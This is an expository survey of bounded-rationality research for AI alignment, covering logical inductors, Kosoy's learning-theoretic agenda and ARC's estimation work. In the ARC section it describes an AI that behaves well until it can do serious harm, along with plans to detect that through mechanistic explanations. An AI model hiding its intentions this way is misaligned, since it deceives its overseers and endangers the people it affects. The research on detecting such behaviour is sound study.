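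Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose only two traders are interested in a statement. At price p, the first buys 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/4, and the second buys 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/8, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05, so the firm's net trade is zero. With many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough.

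On day n the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain stays below $1. But if any trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its losses on the other traders' orders are limited. Therefore no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that philosophers and logicians had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and safety from exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

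For example, each price settles on a limit. If a price kept rising above 60 cents and falling back below 40 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limits also obey the ordinary laws of probability. Theorems get a limit of 1, and statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute get a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The inductor's behavior before the limit matters more for a limited reasoner. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems whose proofs keep getting longer. The inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start again, without ever risking more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved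 formulas after checking enough of them.

The "days" in this theorem are steps of the algorithm, and a single step may take an enormous amount of computation. A theorem prover given the same total time would prove many of these theorems first. But the result also covers sequences of theorems whose proofs grow in length too fast for the prover to do this.

If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The inductor cannot solve the halting problem. But if a program never stops, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "this program stops within f(n) steps" approaches zero as n increases. This holds even if the axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever.

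Another theorem shows that an inductor can approximately trust its later beliefs. An agent that insists on proof cannot accept in general that whatever it later proves is true, because of Löb's theorem. But given that an inductor will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it now assigns the statement a probability of at least about 95%. The exceptions are paradoxical statements, such as one that is true exactly when its future probability is below 50%. Given that this future probability will be 50% or more, the inductor now assigns the statement a probability near zero, because the statement would then be false. The theorem handles such cases by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. It is about beliefs, however, and does not show that an agent would build a successor like itself.

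### Fast traders and a slow market

The traders in this theory must run in polynomial time, but the inductor need not. An inductor that ran in polynomial time would fail the theory's test, because a polynomial-time trader could run a copy of it and learn in advance the exact price of the statement "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price was going to be 49.99 cents, the statement would be true and the trader would buy; if 50 cents, it would be false and the trader would sell. The trader would gain about 50 cents each time. For much the same reason, a predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence has to be slower than polynomial time.

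The choice of polynomial time is also fairly arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders would give a faster but less capable inductor. For a looser limit, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that a polynomial-time inductor's prices on certain widely spaced days already form an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit.

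*Logical Induction* gives no formula for its algorithm's running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They also prove that no inductor can have a computable bound on how long its prices take to become accurate. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any given statement is a theorem, but no program can do this for every statement. The program would search for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after the bound had passed, which would show that no proof exists. One of these searches would always succeed.

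The inductor also has no way to prioritize a particular question. Its owner may urgently need to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true, but cannot direct the algorithm's effort toward it. By contrast, Horvitz's intensive-care program weighed the value of a better estimate against the harm of delay. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

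The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a rival programme based on learning theory, objects that the guarantees come without useful rates and concern accurate beliefs without connecting them to success at any goal. She explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that rates matter because, if a plan for safe AI depends on the AI learning human values, its designers have to know that it can learn them in a practical amount of time.

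Garrabrant and colleagues had conceded most of this, calling their algorithm theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". They hoped it would inspire faster methods, since even Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggested trying a small set of very fast traders in a narrow field of reasoning and finding approximate prices with standard optimisation methods. Experiments would be needed to show whether this works.

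### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

MIRI's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The original version had no time limit. A bounded version, FairBot-k, checks every proof of at most k symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. It is not obvious that two copies of FairBot-k would still cooperate, because Löb's argument uses proofs about proofs. These can be longer than the proofs they describe, so the argument might always need more symbols than the programs can check.

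Critch's 2016 version of Löb's theorem implies that two copies of FairBot-k cooperate if k is large enough. The theorem applies to a family of statements P(k), one for each number k. Suppose a theory proves that, for every large enough k, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, where f grows faster than the logarithm of k. The theory then proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. Let P(k) be "FairBot-k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be k. The condition holds because FairBot-k cooperates if there is a proof of at most k symbols that its copy will cooperate with it.

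The logarithm appears because one general proof covers every large k. To apply it to a particular k, you only have to write out the digits of k a few times. Suppose the general proof has a million symbols and each digit of k adds ten. For k = 2,000,000, which has seven digits, the complete proof has 1,000,070 symbols, well within the limit.

The theorem limits the length of the proof, but finding the proof is still the hard problem from Gödel's letter. A programmer who knew the proof could supply it, since checking it is quick, but FairBot could then no longer find proofs about unfamiliar opponents.

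### Limiting the reasoner as well

Kosoy and Alexander Appel took an approach closer to ordinary complexity theory in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They begin with a family of questions and a probability distribution over them, as in average-case complexity. An estimator must run in polynomial time, and it is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a smaller average squared error, except by an amount that shrinks as the questions get longer.

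Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes and asks whether the primes end in the same digit. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. If the product ends in 3 or 7, the primes' last digits must differ. If it ends in 1 or 9, they match about half the time. A program that answers 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second has an average squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for one that always answers 0.25. Someone who could factor the product would make no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers or to get a noticeably better estimate. If no fast way to do better exists, 0.5 is the right estimate in the second case for a reasoner with limited time, even though the question has a definite answer.

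Kosoy and Appel showed that such estimates behave much like ordinary expected values. For example, adding optimal estimates of two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum. Unlike a logical inductor, the estimator itself is fast. But someone has to specify the distribution of questions, and a proof that an optimal estimator exists doesn't always show how to find it. Some of their existence results give the program a little extra information for each size of question, and there may be no known way to compute that information.

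Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed the missing connection to goals in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decisions and learns which of many fast programs, called hypotheses, give good recommendations. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding what the agent expects to earn, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of those promised.

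One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the agent follows the highest bidder that can afford its bid. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 30 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is even. A hypothesis that promises 90 cents from the ticket loses 40 cents on average each time it wins, so a starting allowance of $4 lasts for about ten tests. One that promises 45 cents gains 5 cents on average. Competition pushes the winning bid toward 50 cents, and the agent learns to take the ticket.

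The agent can start with a few hypotheses and add others arbitrarily slowly, so it needs only slightly more time per decision than the slowest hypothesis it is testing. In repeated games, agents of this kind can settle on many outcomes in which each gets more than it could secure alone, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These results address one of Kosoy's complaints because they are about rewards. However, they still describe only long-run behavior, and because the agent judges a recommendation by its immediate reward, it could follow advice that increases that reward but causes harm later.

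### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something they can't prove. Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are an example. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)², which gives about 6,250 pairs below a million. But they aren't independent. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate. If x is not a multiple of 3, then x + 2 is more likely than usual to be a multiple of 3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

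Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Their starting rule is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. They wanted an algorithm that would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments based on this rule and return a best guess. New arguments could change that guess, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else one learns. They left open whether a satisfactory algorithm exists.

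ARC wanted to apply the algorithm to neural networks, as Xu described in an interview with Filan (2023). An AI system might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm, so its earlier outputs would show nothing wrong. Researchers who had a formal explanation of the network's normal good behaviour could check whether the explanation still applied to each new output. If it didn't, they would have a warning even if the output looked normal.

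### A conjecture about coincidences

The plan assumes that a network's good performance has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based this assumption on a principle of the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a conjecture about circuits.

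A circuit is a network of simple operations on bits. It is reversible if each operation can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and:

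- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string makes V accept.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. There would be about 1,000 such cases on average, and the probability of none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such cases for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no such cases, there is some such reason, and that it can be given to V as a short string.

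The advice need not be a proof, since V may also accept some circuits without property P. This makes the conjecture much weaker than the claim that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Given any logical formula, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves the last n bits alone if the first n bits make the formula true, and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when no input makes the formula true. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would therefore imply that every formula that cannot be true has a short, checkable proof of that fact, which would mean NP = coNP.

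The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejected two earlier versions of the conjecture. The first was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could test those without any advice by trying a few random inputs. The second was about circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros, but ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions, so a surprising-looking property may be common among them. ARC expects that the present conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it turned out to be false for an interesting reason, ARC might change its research direction.

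There is little evidence so far. Eric Neyman reports experiments in which small reversible circuits with the property had obvious structure that explained it, but small circuits may be easier to understand than large ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a further plausible assumption would make the conjecture stronger. According to the informal notes *refuting NCP*, the principle should hold for roughly compressible systems but not in general.

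ARC also has to distinguish outrageous coincidences from ordinary ones. ARC researcher Jacob Hilton suggests considering the length of a coincidence's description. There are 1,024 ten-bit descriptions. If each describes something with a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck, and those need no explanation.

### Estimates that beat sampling

FairBot's decision depends on whether a proof exists, whereas later work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how accurate an estimate can be for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, the usual way to estimate a program's average behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the aim as the matching sampling principle: for any type of network or other program, and any degree of precision, there should be a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random programs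 of that type.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. For example, suppose each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 60 of 100 checked numbers score +1 and 40 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator could start from the assumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated, so that the 100 known scores give no information about the rest. It would add the known total of 20 to an expected total of zero for the rest and divide by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000002. The true average is close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is far better here. But it could be badly wrong if its assumptions were false, and someone would then have to supply an argument that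 corrected them.

For simple neural networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and variances, one layer at a time. For example, if a unit outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. For a whole network the calculation is approximate, but ARC reports an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling on average over the possible weights.

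Such methods would be most useful for rare events. If a system fails disastrously on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss the failure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work by current and former ARC researchers, reports that methods using a network's internal workings estimate such probabilities better than naive sampling does. ARC hopes eventually to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce it.

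However, a trained network differs from a typical random one, and training may give it structure that makes the estimator fail. By the no-coincidence principle, there should be advice that corrects the estimate. But ARC does not yet fully understand how to find and use such advice in even one non-trivial example. The plan to detect outputs produced for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold, because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

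Complexity theory also suggests that inspecting a finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no polynomial-time observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no feasible analysis could find its structure. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms.

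## Learning agents that must run in polynomial time, 2016 to 2026

Kosoy and Appel's estimators of 2016 compute answers to questions in polynomial time, but an agent also has to choose actions, and its actions affect what it can learn. Kosoy took up this harder problem in the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she first described in 2018. She told Petillo in an interview that the programme starts from AIXI and the mathematics of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), and then aims to find what they are missing.

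Kosoy keeps AIXI's question of how an agent that begins with almost no knowledge can do well in a world it has to discover. But AIXI is optimal only on average under its own prior, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that we observe only one universe, so a good average over imaginary ones is little reassurance. Kosoy therefore wants instead an agent that runs in polynomial time and provably learns to do well in every environment of some large class.

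### Counting lost reward

Learning theorists measure success by regret, the total reward an agent would have earned by following the best policy for its environment from the start, minus what it actually earned. A regret bound limits this loss for every environment in a class. If an agent can lose at most 1 per round and its regret after T rounds is at most √T, it loses at most 100 in the first 10,000 rounds (1% of the maximum) and at most 1,000 in the first million (0.1%). If regret instead grows in proportion to T, the agent may never learn.

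To get such bounds in polynomial time, the agent needs a suitable set of hypotheses with suitable weights. Kosoy calls this missing object a frugal universal prior and wants it to have four properties:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It includes models sophisticated enough for the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description and of the agent's history.
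- If no mistake is irreversible, an agent that does not know which hypothesis is true can learn in polynomial time, with low regret.

No known prior has all four.

| Prior | Favours simple hypotheses | Rich enough | Good policies are feasible to find | Learning is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Speed priors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worlds with a short list of states | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes, without irreversible mistakes |

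The last row refers to Markov decision processes, in which the world is in one of a list of states, and the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state. The time needed to find the best policy grows with the number of states. That time is manageable when there are few states, but a room with 30 objects that can each be in 10 positions has 10³⁰ states.

An agent in such a room would have to use the structure of its world, for example that moving a cup rarely affects the bookshelf. Kosoy is looking for a language that can describe this structure but not intractable problems. One candidate builds large models out of smaller ones that do not interact or that run on different timescales. The best policy for such a model takes time polynomial in the length of the model's description, but in 2023 regret bounds for learning these models were left for later research.

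Neural networks may already learn with something like a frugal prior. Kosoy told Petillo that in some situations it is provably infeasible for one network to learn to imitate another, yet networks often succeed on real problems. The real world presumably has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has described it mathematically. Kosoy mostly leaves the subject to others, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it.

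### The password

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent can't always learn a simple environment quickly. Kosoy's example is a terminal with a password. Suppose the password has 20 bits and the agent enters one bit per step. If all 20 are right, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays logged in. Otherwise it has to start again, with no other penalty.

This environment takes only a few rules and the 20 bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can log in within 20 steps. An agent that doesn't know it may need up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries, or about 21 million steps, and about half as many on average. Each additional bit makes the description one bit longer and the login one step longer, but doubles the number of possible passwords. Kosoy wanted a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the length of the description and the time needed to get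 from one state to another, but this example shows that no such bound is possible.

Each mistake by Solomonoff's predictor removes at least half of the remaining weight on its hypotheses, but a wrong password guess rules out only one of a million possibilities.

Kosoy suggests distinguishing between structure, which an agent can infer, and random information, which it can find only by trial and error. The terminal's rules are structure and its password is random information. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that treats the two differently. An existing mathematical measure, sophistication, separates them by taking a nearly shortest description of an object, made up of a program and an input, and counting only the program as structure. But sophistication ignores how long the program takes to run, and to an agent with limited computing time, something with a simple structure can be indistinguishable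 from noise.

### Structure that a limited observer cannot find

Suppose a cipher turns a secret key into a million bits that look random, and the shortest program that prints them, including the key, is 5,000 bits long. Solomonoff's predictor then makes at most 5,000 mistakes. If the cipher is secure, any predictor with a feasible running time gets about half a million bits wrong.

Kosoy connects this difficulty to research on time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this length for every string. The time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within a set time, such as n² steps for a string of n bits. An algorithm can compute this version by running every short program for that long, but this search takes exponential time.

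In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that this search is hard to avoid exactly when modern cryptography is possible. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators (which expand a short random seed into a long string that looks random) all exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible. Liu and Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails to compute it on at least a small fraction of strings, such as 1 in n² strings of length n.

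One half of the proof uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for the allowed time, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program prints. Inverting this function means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints a given string. Anyone who could do that efficiently could find the string's complexity by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first success. So if the complexity is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

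The other half starts from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs have short descriptions, the generator plus a seed, while nearly all random strings do not. An algorithm that computed the complexity of every string could therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings and break the generator. An algorithm that is right about only most strings might still fail on an ordinary generator's outputs, because they are so few, so Liu and Pass had to build a special generator.

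In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin had proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can extrapolate the output of every polynomial-time program. Earlier arguments against fast universal predictors used an environment that runs a copy of the predictor, and so needs more time than the predictor does. A secure cipher, by contrast, can defeat predictors that use far more time than the cipher itself. So if private-key cryptography is possible, a frugal prior can't both include every polynomial-time world and let a polynomial-time agent predict all of them. The agent would have to treat some data as noise, as people do with an encrypted file.

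Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a measure of how much structure a limited observer can find. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data X, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to this observer.

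Suppose the data are a million bits long. A 100-bit program that models them as coin flips leaves all million bits unexplained, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program that captures many patterns leaves 700,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 750,000. If no other program within the time limit has a smaller total, the epiplexity is 50,000. An observer with more time might be able to use a 1,000-bit program that simulates the source exactly, and the epiplexity for that observer would be only 1,000.

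An observer with limited computing time can have more to learn than one with ample time. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid turn on and off according to a short rule. An observer with enough time can just apply the rule, but a limited observer does better by learning to recognise the moving shapes the rule produces and learning how they behave. This may take a longer program than the rule itself.

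Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure for a polynomial-time observer. Its time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is nevertheless low, because a short, fast program containing the seed can print it, but the observer has no feasible way to find the seed.

The order in which an observer receives information can also matter. Without time limits, the amount of information in x plus the amount y adds to it is nearly the same as the amount in y plus the amount x adds to it. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites proofs that this symmetry fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, someone who sees two large primes can easily compute their product, so being told the product adds almost nothing. But if factoring is infeasible, someone who sees the product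 first still learns something from being told the primes.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simplest method adds up how far the network's prediction error during training exceeds its final error. If the excess averages 0.2 bits per token over a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the estimate is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. Higher estimates accompanied better performance on unfamiliar tasks, although the structure a network learns need not be useful for any particular task. The theory is further behind, because epiplexity has been proved only to reach amounts that grow with the logarithm of the data's length, while the estimates for some natural data grow much faster. The theory also concerns observers, whereas in Kosoy's password game what the agent sees depends on what it tries, and a regret bound would have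 to take this into account.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can try a million passwords because each failure leaves it where it started. Many real mistakes, such as walking off a cliff, are irreversible, and learning theorists call them traps. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door leads to nothing. In another, the doors are swapped. An agent that goes left has no regret in the first world, but in the second its regret grows by 1 every round. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 1/2 per round in both worlds. If an agent's class of possible worlds includes both, it cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. AIXI's class includes many such pairs.

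If we give up regret bounds and go back to maximising expected reward under a prior, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when there are traps, although each hypothesis on its own may be easy. For example, suppose an agent has to set 100 switches, and a door then opens if the settings satisfy a rule such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 40 is on", and locks forever if they don't. The agent has a list of possible rules but doesn't know which one is in force. If it knew, it could satisfy the rule with a single switch. To be certain of success without knowing, it needs a setting that satisfies every rule on the list. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem for logical formulas, which is NP-complete.

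This problem would be easy if the agent could try again. It could turn all the switches on and, if that failed, turn them all off, because at least one of these settings satisfies any rule of this form. Irreversibility makes the problem hard because the agent has to plan for all of its hypotheses at once instead of finding out which is true.

Kosoy proposes several ways to make progress. One is to look for efficient approximations to the best plan, as computer scientists have done for other NP-hard problems. Another is to have the agent start with actions known to be safe and explore with them, which may reveal other safe actions it can then explore with. A theorist would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions it could have discovered to be safe this way. But with a rich set of hypotheses, the agent can rarely be certain that a new action is safe, and if it sometimes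 takes risks, it again faces the problem of planning for traps.

### When the true world is not a hypothesis

Regret bounds usually assume that the agent's hypotheses include its actual environment, which is called realizability or, in game theory, a grain of truth. An agent with limited computing power has little reason to assume this, because it usually has to be able to simulate a hypothesis to plan with it, and the physical world is too large to simulate.

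If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, Bayesian reasoning can make it confident in whichever false one fits best. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel began developing an alternative called infra-Bayesianism. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, it builds on imprecise probability, in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each action by the worst expected reward the hypothesis allows.

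Suppose a delivery robot can use a lift that works 60% of the time or a corridor full of people. The robot's hypothesis about people implies only that the corridor will work between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on how they behave. An agent that treated every value in this range as equally likely would expect the corridor to work 65% of the time and would take it. An infra-Bayesian agent judges the corridor by its worst case, 40%, and takes the lift.

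In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy worked out how fast such an agent can learn. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and may base the choice on the agent's past behaviour. Regret is measured against the reward that the best action guarantees under the true hypothesis, which is 0.6 per round for the robot. Measuring it against the best policy in hindsight is stricter, and can make regret grow exponentially with episode length.

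Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more precise than others. If the corridor always works at least 80% of the time, and the robot has this as one of its hypotheses, low regret requires it to earn about 0.8 per round in the long run. So the agent can take advantage of people who are more predictable than it first assumed. But a hypothesis that allows anything is always true and guarantees nothing, so the agent needs hypotheses that are both correct and informative.

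Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed reward or help to identify the true hypothesis. It forms its estimates by imitating a prediction market, as a logical inductor does. For worlds with a short list of states, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power. All else being equal, regret after a million episodes would grow by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. This is the agenda's main recent result about agents, and it meets the agenda's standard for learning. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, so it does not meet the standard for computation, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match its square-root growth is an open question.

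In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studied a simpler case in which hypotheses list possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. For example, physics limits how a car can move in the next second but does not determine what the driver will do. The learner predicts a set of outcomes. It makes a mistake if the actual outcome is not in the set, or if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out.

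The second kind of mistake makes learning much slower. Suppose one of 1,000 lamps is always on when the learner looks at it, while the others may be on or off. If the learner predicts "on" for a lamp and sees it off, it rules out only that lamp. Predicting "on or off" for the lamp that is always on is also a mistake, but seeing that lamp on does not reveal it. In the worst case, the learner makes 999 mistakes, while ordinary online learning with 1,000 hypotheses never requires more than 9. Kosoy proved that over N rounds, the best achievable number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the set of hypotheses. These results assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is more likely when the hypotheses leave much open.

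Infra-Bayesianism can also handle situations that involve other agents. In a zero-sum game, each player can treat the other as the adversary that chooses the worst case. If their hypotheses include the game, two such players who can randomise will converge to a Nash equilibrium without sharing a reflective oracle. Games in which both players could gain by cooperating are harder, and Kosoy lists several proposals for them but no general theory. Filan explained in a 2021 interview with Kosoy that infra-Bayesianism is also meant for environments that can simulate what an agent will do later and reward or punish it now.

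### Learning by running programs

A metacognitive agent, in Kosoy's sense, can run programs and observe their output in addition to acting in the world. It treats a program's output as something to learn about from experience. For example, before driving a truck across a bridge, it could run simulations with different loads and use the results to predict the results of simulations that would take too long to run.

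This could help with traps, because running a program rarely does irreversible harm. An agent that survives long enough can make many mistakes about computations, learn from them, and then plan more carefully in the outside world. It could also help with realizability. The statement "the world behaves like program p" may be short even if p is far too slow to run. A metacognitive agent can consider this hypothesis while remaining uncertain about what p does, so its hypotheses can include worlds it could never simulate. It would still never have a complete theory of what programs do, since no program can compute that. Kosoy expects infra-Bayesian beliefs to be useful here too.

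A logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run. Horvitz also asked which computations are worth the resources they use, but this agent would have to learn the answer. Some of its hypotheses would be about the computations it uses to learn, so it might be able to improve its own methods.

As a first step, Kosoy suggests building on research about finite automata, the limited-memory machines of Neyman's games. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton with a polynomial number of queries if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and, whenever it proposes a wrong description, receive an input on which the description fails. An agent can find such counterexamples itself by predicting outputs until a prediction is wrong. General programs are much more varied than small automata, however. *The Learning-Theoretic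 Agenda* presents metacognitive agents as a research direction, without a finished algorithm or a regret bound.

### A group of two

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which does most of this research, consists of Kosoy and Appel. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reports spending of about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. Kosoy asked for a third researcher's salary and expenses for about a year, but the request raised nothing. It lists the group's main subjects as metacognitive agents, interactions between agents, and learning that exploits the world's structure.

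The work has also reached learning theorists outside alignment. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists Kosoy's paper on ambiguous learning for 30 June and a talk by researchers from MIT and Microsoft on achieving low regret "in a Computationally Bounded World" for the next day.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that progress had been good given the number of people involved, but that most of the work remained. She told Petillo that she expected AI to take several decades to become an existential danger, but acknowledged that others expected human-level AI within ten years. If those others are right, a group of two is unlikely to finish the theory in time, even if it has chosen the right problems.

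## Interactive proofs and AI debate, 2018 to 2026

Kosoy's agenda concerns agents that must act well with limited computing power, whereas research on AI debate concerns how a person with limited time can check the answers of a more capable AI system. Complexity theorists had studied this kind of checking since 1985, when they introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

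### Questioning a stronger prover

The standard example is graph non-isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six points is not isomorphic to two separate triangles, although both have six points, six lines, and two lines at every point. In large graphs such differences can be harder to find, and nobody knows how to write a short proof for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

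A prover with unlimited computing power can still convince a verifier who can do little more than shuffle labels:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this k times, with a new coin toss each time.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell which one the verifier relabelled. If they are isomorphic, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ therefore passes all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

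IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a prover's answers in this way, using random questions. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. Such a verifier can therefore check who wins the game on logical formulas from the first section, even if working out the winner takes exponential time.

The main trick is to turn logic into arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for 3 of the 4 possible settings of x and y. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, x + y − xy is 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 otherwise, so its four values should add up to 3. The verifier first asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. An honest prover answers x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3.

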